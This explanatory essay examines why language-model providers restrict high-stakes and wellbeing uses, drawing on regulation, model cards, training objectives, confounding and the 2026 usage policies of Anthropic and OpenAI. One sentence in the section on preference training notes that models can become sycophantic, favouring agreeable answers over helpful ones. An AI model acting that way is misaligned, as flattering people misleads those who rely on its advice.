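# Using language models in high-stakes decisions and wellbeing support: why providers discourage it and how to validate it

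## What counts as a high-stakes use or wellbeing support

A language model is a computer system trained to continue text. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions, hold conversations and use tools such as web search. People then use it to draft letters, summarise records, answer customers and talk through their troubles. The companies that supply these models discourage or restrict their use for decisions that can seriously affect a person, and for support with mental distress, unless safeguards are in place.

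Neither category has a clear boundary. A clinic that uses a model to reword its opening hours is using it in medicine, but nothing serious depends on the result. A student who chats with a model about exam nerves isn't the subject of a decision, but the conversation can still leave them worse off. The boundaries depend partly on how developers make these models and partly on what happens to an output before it reaches a person.

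### How developers make a language model

Training starts with pre-training, in which the developer feeds the model an enormous collection of text and the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numerical strengths of its internal connections, so that the token that came next would have received a higher probability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge of the world, but as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains, pre-training does not ensure that it will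 follow a user's instructions in a conversation.

Developers therefore fine-tune the base model on curated pairs of instructions and responses, and then train it on human preferences. People compare two responses and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a separate reward model to predict what people would prefer, as *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes. During reinforcement learning, the language model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

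Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with known results and code with tests, so nobody has to judge each attempt.

These training stages reward different things. Pre-training rewards text that resembles other text. Preference training rewards responses that people liked, and people can favour a correct response over a plausible one only if they can tell the two apart. Training on checkable tasks rewards being right, but a patient's message comes with no such check. It may take days to find out whether "routine" was the correct label, and no one may ever find out whether a comforting reply helped a student. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* reports that training a model to reason before it answers also brings clear gains outside maths, in general chat, but the score in that work still comes from a reward model,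 which predicts what people like.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from the system built around it, such as ChatGPT. The system adds a chat interface, web access and content processing, and may include a filter that blocks harmful inputs or outputs. One company can build such a system on another company's model, and most organisations outside the AI industry will encounter language models in that form.

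### Provider, deployer, user and the person affected

In one hypothetical case, a clinic uses a triage assistant built on a language model to sort patients' website messages into emergency, same-day or routine, and a nurse works from the sorted list. In another, a university gives its students a chatbot that talks with them about stress and low mood at any hour. The university does not offer the chatbot as therapy, and it has a counselling service with human staff.

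The provider is the company that trained the underlying model and sets the terms for its use. The clinic and the university are deployers, because each uses a model and is responsible for the result. The user is whoever types into the system or reads its output, such as the nurse at the clinic. The person affected there is the patient, who may never learn that a model processed the message. At the university, the student is both the user and the person affected, so no professional sees a bad answer before it reaches the person it could hurt.

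BigScience, a largely volunteer research collaboration, separated these groups in the documentation for its openly released model, *BLOOM LM* (2022). It listed direct users, indirect users and "others affected", including people exposed to the model's outputs or to decisions based on them.

The EU's AI Act uses the same words a little differently. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. A software firm that builds the triage assistant on somebody else's model and sells it under its own brand would be a provider, and a clinic that commissioned its own assistant might be one too. The narrower sense, meaning the company that trained the model, matters for terms of use because that company writes them. The Act's definition of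 a deployer also excludes personal, non-professional use, so when a student takes the same worries to a general-purpose chatbot at home, there is no deployer, only the company that runs the chatbot.

### From explaining to acting

Long before language models existed, engineers classified automation by how much of a task it takes over. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) offered a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They separated gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and warned that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing it. Uses of language models can be ordered in a similar way, from explaining, through summarising and recommending, to deciding and acting.

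| Step | Clinic's triage assistant | University's support chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Explain | An account of what "same-day" means in the clinic's rules | An account of how stress can affect sleep |
| Summarise | A two-line digest of a patient's long message | A recap of what the student has written so far |
| Recommend | A proposed label, which the nurse confirms or changes | A suggestion to see a counsellor |
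| Decide | A label that fixes the message's place in the queue, with no one checking it | A judgement that the student is safe, so that no member of staff hears of the conversation |
| Act | An automatic reply that sends the patient to hospital | An alert to the counselling service |

Output becomes prescriptive when it tells someone what to do or decides something about them, which on this ladder happens at "recommend". The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) draws the same boundary in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its guidance on which software for clinicians is not regulated as a medical device. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) quotes the key test, which software fails if it "provides a specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output or directive". Under the 2022 version of the guidance, software failed if it gave a single answer instead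 of a list of options. The 2026 version relaxes this. The National Law Review reports that the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a clinician a single recommendation, if that is the only clinically appropriate option and the software meets the other criteria.

The distinction between giving one answer and giving a list is also useful outside the law. A model that labels a case "routine" has made a choice that a list would have left, at least formally, to the reader. But the lower steps, such as summarizing, can still cause harm. If a patient writes four paragraphs about a rash and mentions chest tightness in the last line, a nurse who relies on a summary that omits that line will send the patient to the back of the queue, even though the summary contains no instruction.

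A system's use can still be high-stakes when a person signs off on the final decision. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defined an automated decision system as technology that "either assists or replaces" human judgment. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that a system falls under the directive even if it only supports a decision.

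The designer decides where a system sits on the ladder. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability, and defines it as the extent to which a system is designed to operate without the user's involvement. The clinic could therefore run the same model at any row of the table. At the bottom row, the system starts to resemble an agent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as something that acts, observes the effects and uses that feedback to adapt. It describes the language model as only part of such an agent. The rest is a "harness", ordinary code that calls the model, passes its outputs to tools and loops until the task is complete. It is disputed whether a language model by itself is an agent in any sense that would make it fit to recommend actions.

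### When the stakes are high

A high-stakes use is one in which an error can seriously affect a person's health, safety, rights, money, livelihood or access to services. This definition is based on severity and leaves out probability, although the EU's definition of risk combines the two. It leaves out probability because a deployer has to test a model to learn how often it errs, but needs to know whether a use is high-stakes before deciding how much testing to do.

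Errors of similar size can carry different stakes, depending on whether they can be reversed. Wrongly labelling a repeat prescription request "same-day" wastes an appointment, which the clinic can correct by the afternoon. But if a message describing a stroke is labelled "routine", the delay may do damage that no later correction can undo. The Canadian directive graded decisions partly by reversibility, from Level I, where impacts are often "reversible and brief", to Level IV, where they are often "irreversible and perpetual".

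Whether the person can contest the result also matters. Someone who loses a benefit usually gets a letter and can appeal, but the patient marked "routine" doesn't see the label or the reasons for it, and would have little time to object anyway. If nobody can challenge an error, it is permanent in practice, even if it could have been reversed.

The Canadian government scores considerations like these. Federal departments must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions on risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 on mitigation. The percentage score places a system in one of four levels, with "high impact" starting at 51% and "very high impact" at 76%. Good mitigation lowers the score only a little. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points may deduct 15% from its raw risk score, so a system at 80%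 would fall to 68%, from very high to high impact, while one at 60% would fall to 51% and remain high impact. This seems the right way to treat safeguards in general. Human review can make a high-stakes use acceptable, but the use remains high-stakes because the harm would be the same if the review failed.

Even so, the tool is only a rough guide to stakes. Questions about data carry up to 55 points and questions about impact only 52, so a department can score high or low for reasons that have little to do with what happens to the person affected. The Secretariat also counts recourse as a mitigation, whereas the definition here treats a lack of recourse as part of what makes an error serious.

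The consequences of an error are a better guide to whether a use is high-stakes than its subject matter, though they are harder to assess. A list of sensitive fields such as medicine, law and finance is easy to apply, but it includes questions about a clinic's opening hours and can miss a landlord's chatbot that gives a tenant the wrong deadline for answering an eviction notice.

### Why wellbeing support is hard to place

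Wellbeing support is conversation meant to help with stress, low mood, loneliness or distress, whether or not anyone offers it as treatment. The definition is this broad because regulators often go by a product's intended use, which can differ from how people actually use it. Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA’s 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a law firm's briefing, advises makers of wellness products to limit their claims to general wellness and avoid claims about specific diseases or conditions. A university can follow that advice by describing its chatbot as a tool for everyday stress, but a student who starts by writing about a missed deadline may be writing about suicide ten minutes later.

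Definitions based on decisions are hard to apply to wellbeing support. Canada's directive, for example, covers decisions that affect legal rights, privileges or interests, and a sympathetic reply is not one of those. Suppose a student tells a chatbot that seminars make her anxious, and it replies that missing one to recover is fine, which is reasonable advice. She returns each week and gets much the same reply. By the end of term she has stopped attending and talks about it only to the chatbot. A reviewer might pass any one of those replies on its own. Because the harm comes from the sequence, reviewers should assess the whole conversation, or several weeks of conversations.

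The EU's definitions fit this case better. They include "content" among an AI system's outputs, alongside recommendations and decisions, and a "serious incident" includes a malfunction that leads "directly or indirectly" to death or serious harm to someone's health.

At every turn, the chatbot implicitly decides whether to continue the conversation or bring in a person. For a student at risk, this is a triage decision much like the clinic's. That is a good reason to treat an open-ended support chatbot as a high-stakes use even if nearly all of its conversations are about coursework, since the university can't control which students bring which problems to it. This reasoning wouldn't apply to a tool that plays a fixed breathing exercise and takes no free text.

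### Where the warning came from

Warnings of this kind predate ChatGPT. The first version of BigScience's model card for BLOOM, a language model covering 45 natural languages, is dated 26 May 2022. A model card is a document in which developers describe a model and its limits. In BLOOM's card, BigScience put "high-stakes settings" out of scope, along with critical decisions and any use with material consequences for someone's livelihood or wellbeing. It excluded biomedical, legal and financial uses, as well as scoring people for jobs, education or credit. For definitions, BigScience referred to two then-proposed laws, the EU's AI Act and the US Algorithmic Accountability Act. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the card's prohibitions later informed the restrictions in BLOOM's licence.

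BigScience's stated reason is that the model produces content that appears factual but is not correct. The model card lists summarisation among the tasks a model like BLOOM can serve but rules out "creating reliable summaries", so the objection is more to relying on the output than to producing it. The card also gives little evidence to justify reliance. For the one-billion-parameter version, it reports only training loss, validation loss and a perplexity of 21.9, which means roughly that the model was as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 22 equally likely ones. These figures don't measure how well the model would sort patients.

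BLOOM was a base model, and developers have added a great deal to language models since. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that leading systems match or exceed experts on standardised evaluations in a range of professional and scientific subjects. It also finds that these systems still sometimes give false information, and that pre-deployment test results often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice. BigScience's reason is therefore somewhat weaker now, and a deployer can no longer settle the question by citing a model card from 2022.

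On 2 June 2022, a week after the BLOOM card, three companies that sold access to language models, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, published joint recommendations in OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022). They urged providers to name the domains where a model's use "requires extra scrutiny" and to prohibit unsuitable high-risk uses, such as classifying people by protected characteristics. They also asked providers to document known weaknesses and include safety practices for particular uses, because prevention cannot always remove the potential for unintended harm. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft added statements of support. The companies called the principles preliminary and expected them to change significantly. They did not list the domains, which left each provider to name its own in its usage policy, and they did not mention emotional support.

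## Whether a language model is fit to recommend actions

BigScience objected to high-stakes use because its model stated falsehoods as if they were facts, an objection that weakens as models become more accurate. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, has published an objection that accuracy alone wouldn't answer. The risks section of *Pharia-1-LLM-7B-control*, its model card for a small language model, begins, "Language models are not agents and not optimized for prescriptive actions." The company then asks for additional guardrails wherever people use a model in high-stakes environments, for critical decisions or to support someone's wellbeing. The release dates to August 2024, according to the commit history of a companion model, *Pharia-1-LLM-7B-control-aligned* (2024). Aleph Alpha repeated the warning word for word in a later card, *llama-3_1-8b-tfree-hat-sft*.

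Other parts of the Pharia card don't entirely fit its warning. Aleph Alpha writes that customers can align the model to their preferences, which makes it "suitable for critical applications", and lists classification and labelling among the intended uses. The clinic's triage assistant classifies and labels messages. So the warning makes more sense as advice about how far to rely on a label like "routine", since the company can't mean that a model should never produce one.

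Aleph Alpha gives no argument for the sentence. With the missing step filled in, it would run roughly like this:

1. A language model is not an agent.
2. Developers do not optimise language models for prescriptive action. No stage of training rewards the result for the person who follows the advice.
3. If a system is not an agent, or nobody has optimised it for prescriptive action, it is unfit to recommend actions on its own where an error could seriously hurt someone.
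4. So anyone who uses a language model in that way needs additional safeguards.

Step 3 is the one that Aleph Alpha leaves out, and the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

### What training rewards

Pre-training fits a single quantity:

P(next token | all the tokens before it)

For each token in the training text, the loss is −log(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. Training lowers the average loss. A token assigned a probability of 90% adds about 0.11 to the total, and one assigned 1% adds about 4.6. The loss doesn't depend on what the word means, so assigning 1% to "emergency" when that word comes next adds the same loss as assigning 1% to "Tuesday" when that word comes next. Aleph Alpha trained Pharia on this objective over 7.7 trillion tokens.

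A good recommendation is the solution to another problem:

choose the action a that maximises Σ P(outcome | do(a), situation) × benefit(outcome)

The sum runs over everything that might happen to the person. The notation do(a), from the mathematics of causation, means that someone intervenes to take action a, rather than that records show people took it. Using the formula therefore requires an estimate of what acting would change and a measure of how good each result is for the person. Plenty of training text is relevant to both, such as reports of clinical trials and arguments about what patients value, but the pre-training loss doesn't require the model to combine them into a choice.

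Preference training comes closer, because it at least ranks responses by quality. In the usual version, the reward model gives each response a score r, and training fits the scores so that

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Aleph Alpha used Direct Preference Optimization, which skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the compared pairs. In Aleph Alpha's tests with prompts designed to elicit unsafe answers, the version without this training gave unsafe answers 35.0% of the time, and the aligned version did so 8.9% of the time. This suggests that comparisons can teach a model much about which advice people consider dangerous.

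A rater sees two pieces of text but doesn't learn whether the patient got better. The rater may favour the more agreeable answer, which is one source of sycophancy. Sometimes people are even less directly involved in training. For its later models, Aleph Alpha had two of Alibaba's Qwen models write responses to the training prompts, and used another language model to filter some of the German responses for quality.

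An experiment on personal advice suggests that people can accept a model's advice without benefiting from it. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* describes a 2025 study by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, with 2,302 participants. People asked a version of ChatGPT for advice in a 20-minute conversation. Two weeks later, 75% said they had followed it, as did 60% of those with severe problems and high-stakes recommendations. Yet they ended up no better off than people who had only had a casual conversation with the model. The results are self-reported and cover a short period, and the study doesn't show that the advice was bad. But if a model were trained on whether people accept its advice, most of those conversations would have counted as successes.

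Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks does reward outcomes, but these are results such as whether code works or a maths answer is correct. Neither kind of training normally uses information about what happened to the person advised, so on that point Aleph Alpha's claim about optimisation holds for the methods developers commonly describe.

### Why records of past decisions can mislead

This gap matters even if the training text contains many records of what doctors did and how patients fared, because a model can fit those records well without learning which treatments work. Suppose 2,000 patients have the same illness, half of them severely, and doctors give a treatment mostly to the severe cases.

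| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 800 patients, 50% recover | 200 patients, 30% recover |
| Mild cases | 200 patients, 90% recover | 800 patients, 80% recover |
| All cases | 1,000 patients, 58% recover | 1,000 patients, 70% recover |

The treatment helps by 20 percentage points in severe cases and 10 in mild ones. It appears to do harm in the bottom row because the treated patients were sicker to begin with. Severity is a confounder because it influences both who gets the treatment and who recovers.

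The two calculations differ only in their weights. Among treated patients, 80% are severe, so the records give

P(recover | treated) = 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%

If a doctor treated everyone, half the patients would be severe, as they are in the population:

P(recover | do(treat)) = 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%

If severity is the only confounder, treating no one would give 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 80% = 55%. Someone who took the bottom row at face value would withhold the treatment, and 300 fewer of the 2,000 patients would recover than if everyone had received it.

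Copying the doctors is safer than trusting the raw comparison, but it isn't ideal. Under the doctors' decisions, 1,280 of the 2,000 patients recover, or 64%. An imitator that has no data on severity learns that doctors treat half of all patients, so it treats a random half, and 62.5% recover. It does slightly worse because the doctors matched treatment to severity.

A language model that receives the whole table can work out the 70% by the steps above, since models train on textbooks that explain confounding. The example shows what can result from fitting or copying records when nothing prompts that reasoning. The example also depends on someone having recorded severity. If the notes give only treatment and recovery, reasoning can't recover the missing severity data, though a careful reasoner could point out that it's missing. A patient's website message is often incomplete in this way, because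 it leaves out what a nurse would see in the waiting room.

### When a model's own words become evidence

A related but separate problem arises when a system trained to predict an expert's behaviour begins to choose actions itself, and its own choices join the history from which it predicts the next step. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a report from DeepMind, examines this problem.

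Their smallest example has two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so every opened box in the recorded data contains a prize. A model trained on those data has to choose without knowing where the prize is, and it picks each box with a probability of 50%. If it then predicts the contents from what usually follows in the data when someone opens that box, it gives a prize a probability of 100%, whichever box it picked. The correct probability is still 50%, because a blind choice carries no information about the contents.

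The model errs when it treats its own choice as if the informed expert had made it. Ortega and colleagues correct this by entering the choice as an intervention, do(box 1), which leaves the model's belief about the prize's location unchanged. The model may then learn from what it finds in the box, but not from having chosen to open it.

The researchers also ran a longer version, a gambling game with five arms. The best arm paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%, and the simulated expert pulled the best arm 60% of the time. In two of three 20-round runs, the model that counted its own past choices as expert evidence got stuck mostly on a losing arm. When the researchers entered past choices as interventions, the model ended up favouring the best arm in all three runs. These results illustrate the mechanism, but three runs are too few to show how often it would occur.

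A language model's actions are the words it writes. Suppose a student writes to the university's chatbot, "I'm just tired of everything", and the chatbot replies that exam season is exhausting. The student answers, "Yeah, I guess." In ordinary text, someone who attributes a friend's tiredness to exams often has a reason, such as having seen the friend revise all week, but the chatbot was guessing. If its next reply assumes that exams are the cause, it will be treating that guess as fact, even though the student's vague agreement did little to test it.

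Ortega and colleagues expected the effect to be small when the user's words make the situation clear, and large when they are ambiguous and the system can't find out more. People often talk about distress indirectly, so the ambiguous case is more likely there. They wrote that "imitation requires knowing the reasons behind actions". Their remedy was to let the model act during training, have an expert who knows the hidden facts say what they would have done, and train the model towards that choice. Old transcripts can't supply these choices, because the expert in them was responding to a different conversation.

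The result applies most directly to a model that has had only pre-training. Developers now also train models on the models' own responses, which should weaken the effect where the reward reveals the error. An exam result or a failed software test would reveal it, but a wrong guess about why a student is tired might never be discovered. Deployers should therefore test for this weakness in long conversations rather than assume that it remains or that training has removed it.

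### When the likeliest answer is the wrong advice

Even a model with perfect probabilities could give bad advice if it simply reported the likeliest answer. Suppose the clinic decides that missing an emergency is 50 times as bad as referring someone needlessly. Let p be the probability that a message describes an emergency, and let a correct decision cost nothing. Referring the patient then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × 1, and not referring has an expected cost of p × 50. Referral is the better choice when

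50p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/51, or about 2%

In general, the threshold is the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a miss. It is 50% only when the two errors are equally harmful.

If 100 people send messages about indigestion after a heavy meal and five of them are having a heart attack, "routine" is the most likely label for every message and would be right 95 times. It would also miss five emergencies. If missing one emergency is as bad as making 50 needless referrals, missing five is as bad as making 250. Referring all 100 people would lead to only 95 needless referrals, so labeling every message "routine" is much worse advice.

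Next-token training doesn't take the number 50 into account, and neither does a program that picks whichever label the model rates highest. A deployer such as the clinic can supply it, either by having the model estimate p and using ordinary code to compare the estimate with 2%, or by stating in the instructions how harmful each kind of error is. Separating the estimate from the decision addresses much of the worry about prescriptive output, because the clinic then makes the value judgement openly.

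The estimate also has to be precise, because at this threshold the difference between 1% and 4% decides whether a patient gets help. A model that is overconfident about harmless explanations will do harm while appearing accurate. Someone also has to decide how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. For the university, missing a student at risk is clearly worse than offering a counsellor unnecessarily, but unnecessary offers can also do harm. Students who get a crisis number whenever they mention stress may stop writing honestly, which would make a real emergency harder to detect.

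### Whether a model is an agent

Aleph Alpha's other claim, that language models are not agents, is harder to assess because researchers use "agent" in different ways. Ortega and colleagues contradict the claim outright, describing pre-trained language models as "agents that can generate actions by conditioning on previous actions", with text as the action. Nearly anything that produces output in response to input would be an agent in that sense, so a deployer learns very little from the label.

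Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, set a higher bar. They argue that even systems built around language models, with memory and tools attached, aren't agents in the normal sense. Before anyone can credit a thing with goals or plans, they say, it has to be possible to tell that thing apart from its surroundings, recognise it from one moment and one session to the next, and describe it without contradiction. Language models make this difficult in four ways:

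- They keep no record between calls unless someone feeds the earlier text back in.
- They sample their output, so the same question can produce different answers.
- Small changes of wording can produce large changes in the response.
- Everything reaches them as text, including descriptions of a world that they don't otherwise perceive.

These points matter to the clinic, whatever they show about agency. If the assistant labels the same message "same-day" in the morning and "routine" after lunch, or treats "my chest feels tight" differently from "I have tightness in my chest", patients will get different care for no good reason. Nurses are inconsistent too, so the clinic should compare the assistant's consistency with theirs. Perrier and Bennett want developers to measure these properties before, during and after deployment, which is useful advice even for someone who rejects their account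 of agency. They don't oppose the use of such systems.

Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, make the deeper objection that language models are not linguistic agents in the human sense. They take the enactive approach to cognitive science, which treats language as something living bodies do together in situations where the outcome matters to them. On their account, a linguistic agent needs a body, takes part in a shared activity and is precarious, meaning that it must keep acting to sustain itself and could fail. They argue that language models have none of these features and doubt that current designs could acquire them. They compare mistaking a language model for such an agent to thinking that an Airbus reveals something important about how hummingbirds fly.

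The comparison is good, but it also limits what their argument can show about fitness. An Airbus carries passengers well without flying like a bird. If the triage assistant sorted messages as safely as an experienced nurse, its lack of a body would be no reason to reject the labels. The objection is stronger in wellbeing support, because part of what a student may want from a counsellor is the attention of someone to whom the conversation matters. A system with nothing at stake can't provide that, however well it words its replies.

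A functional definition of an agent avoids much of this. Under the definition that van Duijn and colleagues use, a model that only returns one label isn't an agent, because it never observes the label's effect. If the same model runs in a loop that messages the patient, reads the reply and revises the label, the whole system is an agent. So even if language models are not agents, a product that contains one may be.

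### Models sold as agents

The strongest case against Aleph Alpha's sentence starts from the fact that, by 2026, many companies build such products. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Cohere, a Canadian developer, sells a product called North that lets workers create their own AI agents, and that Cohere's most capable model can use tools to carry out work in business applications. Cohere also advertises its Command models as suited to "agentic" AI. Aleph Alpha's own platform documentation includes tool calling and asynchronous jobs. In April 2026, Aleph Alpha, which wrote "not agents", and Cohere announced that they planned to join forces, according to Schwarz Digits' *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to Form Global AI Powerhouse* (2026).

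JMIR Publications reports that Utah's drug regulator approved a pilot of Legion Health AI, a language-model tool that issues refills for psychiatric prescriptions. Issuing a refill goes beyond explaining or recommending a treatment, because the tool itself takes the action.

The objection is also technical, because reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps optimises a model for action. The model takes an action, the software environment responds, and developers reward sequences of actions that complete the task. A model trained this way has learnt from the consequences of its own behaviour, so describing it only as a next-token predictor is out of date. Even Perrier and Bennett grant that such systems appear to amply satisfy the usual criteria for agency. A sentence written in 2024 about a seven-billion-parameter model is not enough to outweigh this evidence.

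The statement "language models are not agents" is therefore too broad. The objection is weaker against the claim about optimisation, because it shows optimisation for a different target. A coding agent gets its reward as soon as the tests run, and its developer can reset the environment and try again thousands of times. A clinic may learn a patient's outcome late or never. If it does learn the outcome, it sees only what followed the label it used, and it can't rerun the patient with a different one. Some of what a model gains from checkable tasks, such as following a long chain of conditions without losing one, probably carries over to triage. A deployer has to test how much carries over, since a high score on software tasks doesn't show this.

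Cohere seems to make a similar distinction. Its *Command R and Command R+ Model Card* warns customers not to use language models to make decisions about individuals, and gives ranking CVs as an example because of the models' known biases. Its *Usage Policy* also classes automated decisions about people in healthcare, employment and similar fields as high-risk. Selling an agent that completes office work is consistent with cautioning customers against letting it decide who gets an interview.

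A language model holds no licence and bears no liability, even if it outperforms most professionals in an exam. By contrast, a nurse who mislabels a stroke can lose her registration, and the patient can sue her employer. The Utah pilot doesn't change the model's status, because the regulator permitted the use of a tool and didn't admit the model to a profession. A person or an organisation therefore has to be responsible for the model's recommendations. This doesn't show that the recommendations are poor, since a thermometer has no licence or liability either.

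### What is left of the argument

Aleph Alpha's argument assumes, without stating it, that people may rely on a system's recommendations only if the system is an agent and has been trained for prescriptive action. This assumption now looks like the weakest step in the argument. A triage chart on a clinic wall that says to call an ambulance for chest pain with sweating is not an agent and was never trained. Nurses can still reasonably rely on it if its makers checked what happened to patients whom staff sorted by it. Being an agent isn't sufficient either, since a system can pursue the wrong goal very competently.

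The claim about agency can be dropped, because it's false of many current products and the conclusion doesn't depend on it. The claim about optimisation describes common practice, but not a permanent limit. A developer could in principle train a model on patients' outcomes if the data came from trials or recorded enough about each patient to deal with confounding. The missing step needs replacing with a weaker claim that is easier to defend: where an error could seriously hurt someone, nobody should rely on a system's recommendations without evidence of how following them affects people. Ordinary training doesn't produce that evidence, so the call for safeguards is still justified.

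This version requires more work from the university than from the clinic. The clinic can compare the assistant's labels with those of experienced nurses and, for many patients, with a later diagnosis. The university would need to know how students are doing weeks after a conversation and how they would have done without it, neither of which appears in a transcript.

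## What providers and the law allow

Before gathering that evidence, the clinic or the university should check whether it may use a language model this way, and on what conditions. Some conditions are in the provider's terms, which are a contract, and a deployer that breaks them can lose access to the model its product runs on. The rest are in the law, which applies whichever model the deployer picks.

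Two major providers, Anthropic and OpenAI, rewrote their terms in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced its changes on 8 October in *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), and its *Usage Policy* (2026) has an effective date of 12 November. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) is dated 20 November. Both companies changed whom the rules bind and what they cover, so a deployer that checked its product against the 2025 versions has to check again.

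### Anthropic's conditions

Anthropic first set special conditions for high-risk uses in June 2024, covering seven categories: law, healthcare, insurance, finance, employment and housing, academic testing and admissions, and journalism. If a model's output advised the public or decided something about an individual, a qualified professional in the field had to review it first. The business also had to tell its customers that it was using Anthropic's services. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (August 2025) explained that the conditions applied to consumer-facing outputs, not to dealings between businesses.

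The 2026 policy lists eleven "high-risk areas": legal advice, medicine, finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, access to healthcare, public benefits, and legal status and adjudication. Journalism is no longer on the list, as Rijo (2026) notes when comparing the two latest versions in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*. Anthropic also defines the areas more precisely. In 2024, healthcare meant anything "affecting healthcare decisions". The medical area now includes interpreting someone's symptoms to triage them, and the area for access to healthcare includes setting triage or waitlist priority, so the clinic's assistant explicitly falls into two areas.

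In all eleven areas, a qualified person with the authority to change a recommendation must "meaningfully review" it before it reaches someone who might rely on it, or before anyone uses it to carry out a decision. A qualified person has the training or experience to evaluate the output, and a licence if the law requires one for the activity.

The timing of the nurse's review could be a problem for the clinic. Suppose the assistant labels 40 messages overnight, and the nurse starts at the top of the sorted list in the morning. By the time she reaches message 31, labelled "routine", the patient has waited three hours because of a label she hadn't seen. On a strict reading, the model's decision took effect before anyone reviewed it. To be safe, the nurse should check all 40 labels before she works through the list.

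The deployer must also tell the person who receives the advice, or who is the subject of the decision, that AI helped produce it, but no longer has to name Anthropic. Search Engine Journal's *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers* describes the 2025 duty as applying when a deployer delivered outputs directly to individuals. That wording might not have covered a patient who never sees the label, but the current rule does, so the clinic needs a notice beside its message form.

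The conditions also no longer distinguish between consumers and businesses. Anthropic exempts business operations only if they don't involve advice or decisions about a specific individual. A software firm that sells the triage assistant to the clinic can therefore hardly argue that it is exempt just because its customer is another business.

Anthropic exempts several related uses from its review condition, such as general information, wellness content, explanations of a diagnosis that a professional has already given, and internal summaries. The exemption for summaries leaves some risk uncovered, because a summary that omits a key symptom can mislead a nurse as badly as a wrong label, but only the label is subject to review.

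Anthropic also waives human review for a few decisions that are wholly favourable to the individual, where the law permits. These are paying an insurance claim, approving coverage for care that a clinician has ordered, granting eligibility for a healthcare service, and granting or continuing a public benefit. A partial approval doesn't count. Relaxing the rule here is sensible because a mistaken approval mostly costs the insurer or the agency money. Triage isn't on the list, and the same reasoning wouldn't apply to it, because moving one patient up the queue can harm those who are moved down.

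Anthropic bans some uses even with human review, including using its models to "make or suggest" decisions in criminal justice, from opening an investigation to granting early release. The June 2024 version of its policy referred to making determinations, which left more room for a tool that only advised a judge. Courts may still use the models for legal research. It's odd to ban recommendations in criminal justice but allow them, with human review, in asylum claims, since a wrongly refused claim can be as serious and as hard to reverse as a prison sentence.

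Anthropic sets separate conditions for hardware. For example, if a model adjusts a drug dose through a pump without human approval, a qualified person must be able to stop the pump at any time, and a controller independent of the model must enforce the dose limits.

Anthropic describes most of the 2026 changes as clarifications, which seems fair for the list of areas but less so for enforcement. Rijo notes that the company used to act if it learned of a violation and now acts if it suspects one, although it has also added milder responses, such as a warning. A mistaken suspicion could leave the clinic without its assistant, so the clinic needs a way to sort messages by hand.

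### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI's policy restricts tailored advice that only a licensed professional may give. A copy printed on 3 October 2025 barred the "provision" of such advice unless a licensed professional had "appropriate involvement", and gave law and medicine as examples. The 2026 version bars "building or offering AI tools that provide others with" such advice.

The new wording applies to fewer people. Under the old clause, it was unclear whether someone who asked ChatGPT about her own rash was breaking the rules. The 2026 clause is aimed at a company that builds a rash-advice app for other people. OpenAI also now bans stating or implying that the AI holds professional credentials, so the university would be unwise to call its chatbot a "campus therapist".

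OpenAI doesn't define "appropriate involvement", so a deployer could decide that it meets the clause if a doctor designed the app's questions and checked a sample of its answers. Anthropic, by contrast, requires a qualified person to review each recommendation before it reaches the individual. OpenAI's clause also depends on local licensing rules, so the same product could comply in one state and break the terms in another.

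The other clause is now broader. A copy from November 2025 barred automating "high-stakes decisions" in sensitive areas without human review. The 2026 version bars automating high-stakes actions, which OpenAI defines to include decisions, transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect someone's rights, safety or access to essential services. The broader wording suits the agents that companies now sell. An agent that files a benefits claim with a mistake in it may not have decided anything, but the claimant can still lose the money. OpenAI also introduces its list of areas with "such as", so a deployer can't escape the clause just because its field is missing from it.

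OpenAI's usage policy has no exemption for favourable decisions and no general duty to tell people that AI contributed to a decision about them. OpenAI may approve an otherwise prohibited use for a specific partner, case by case, if it considers the safeguards adequate.

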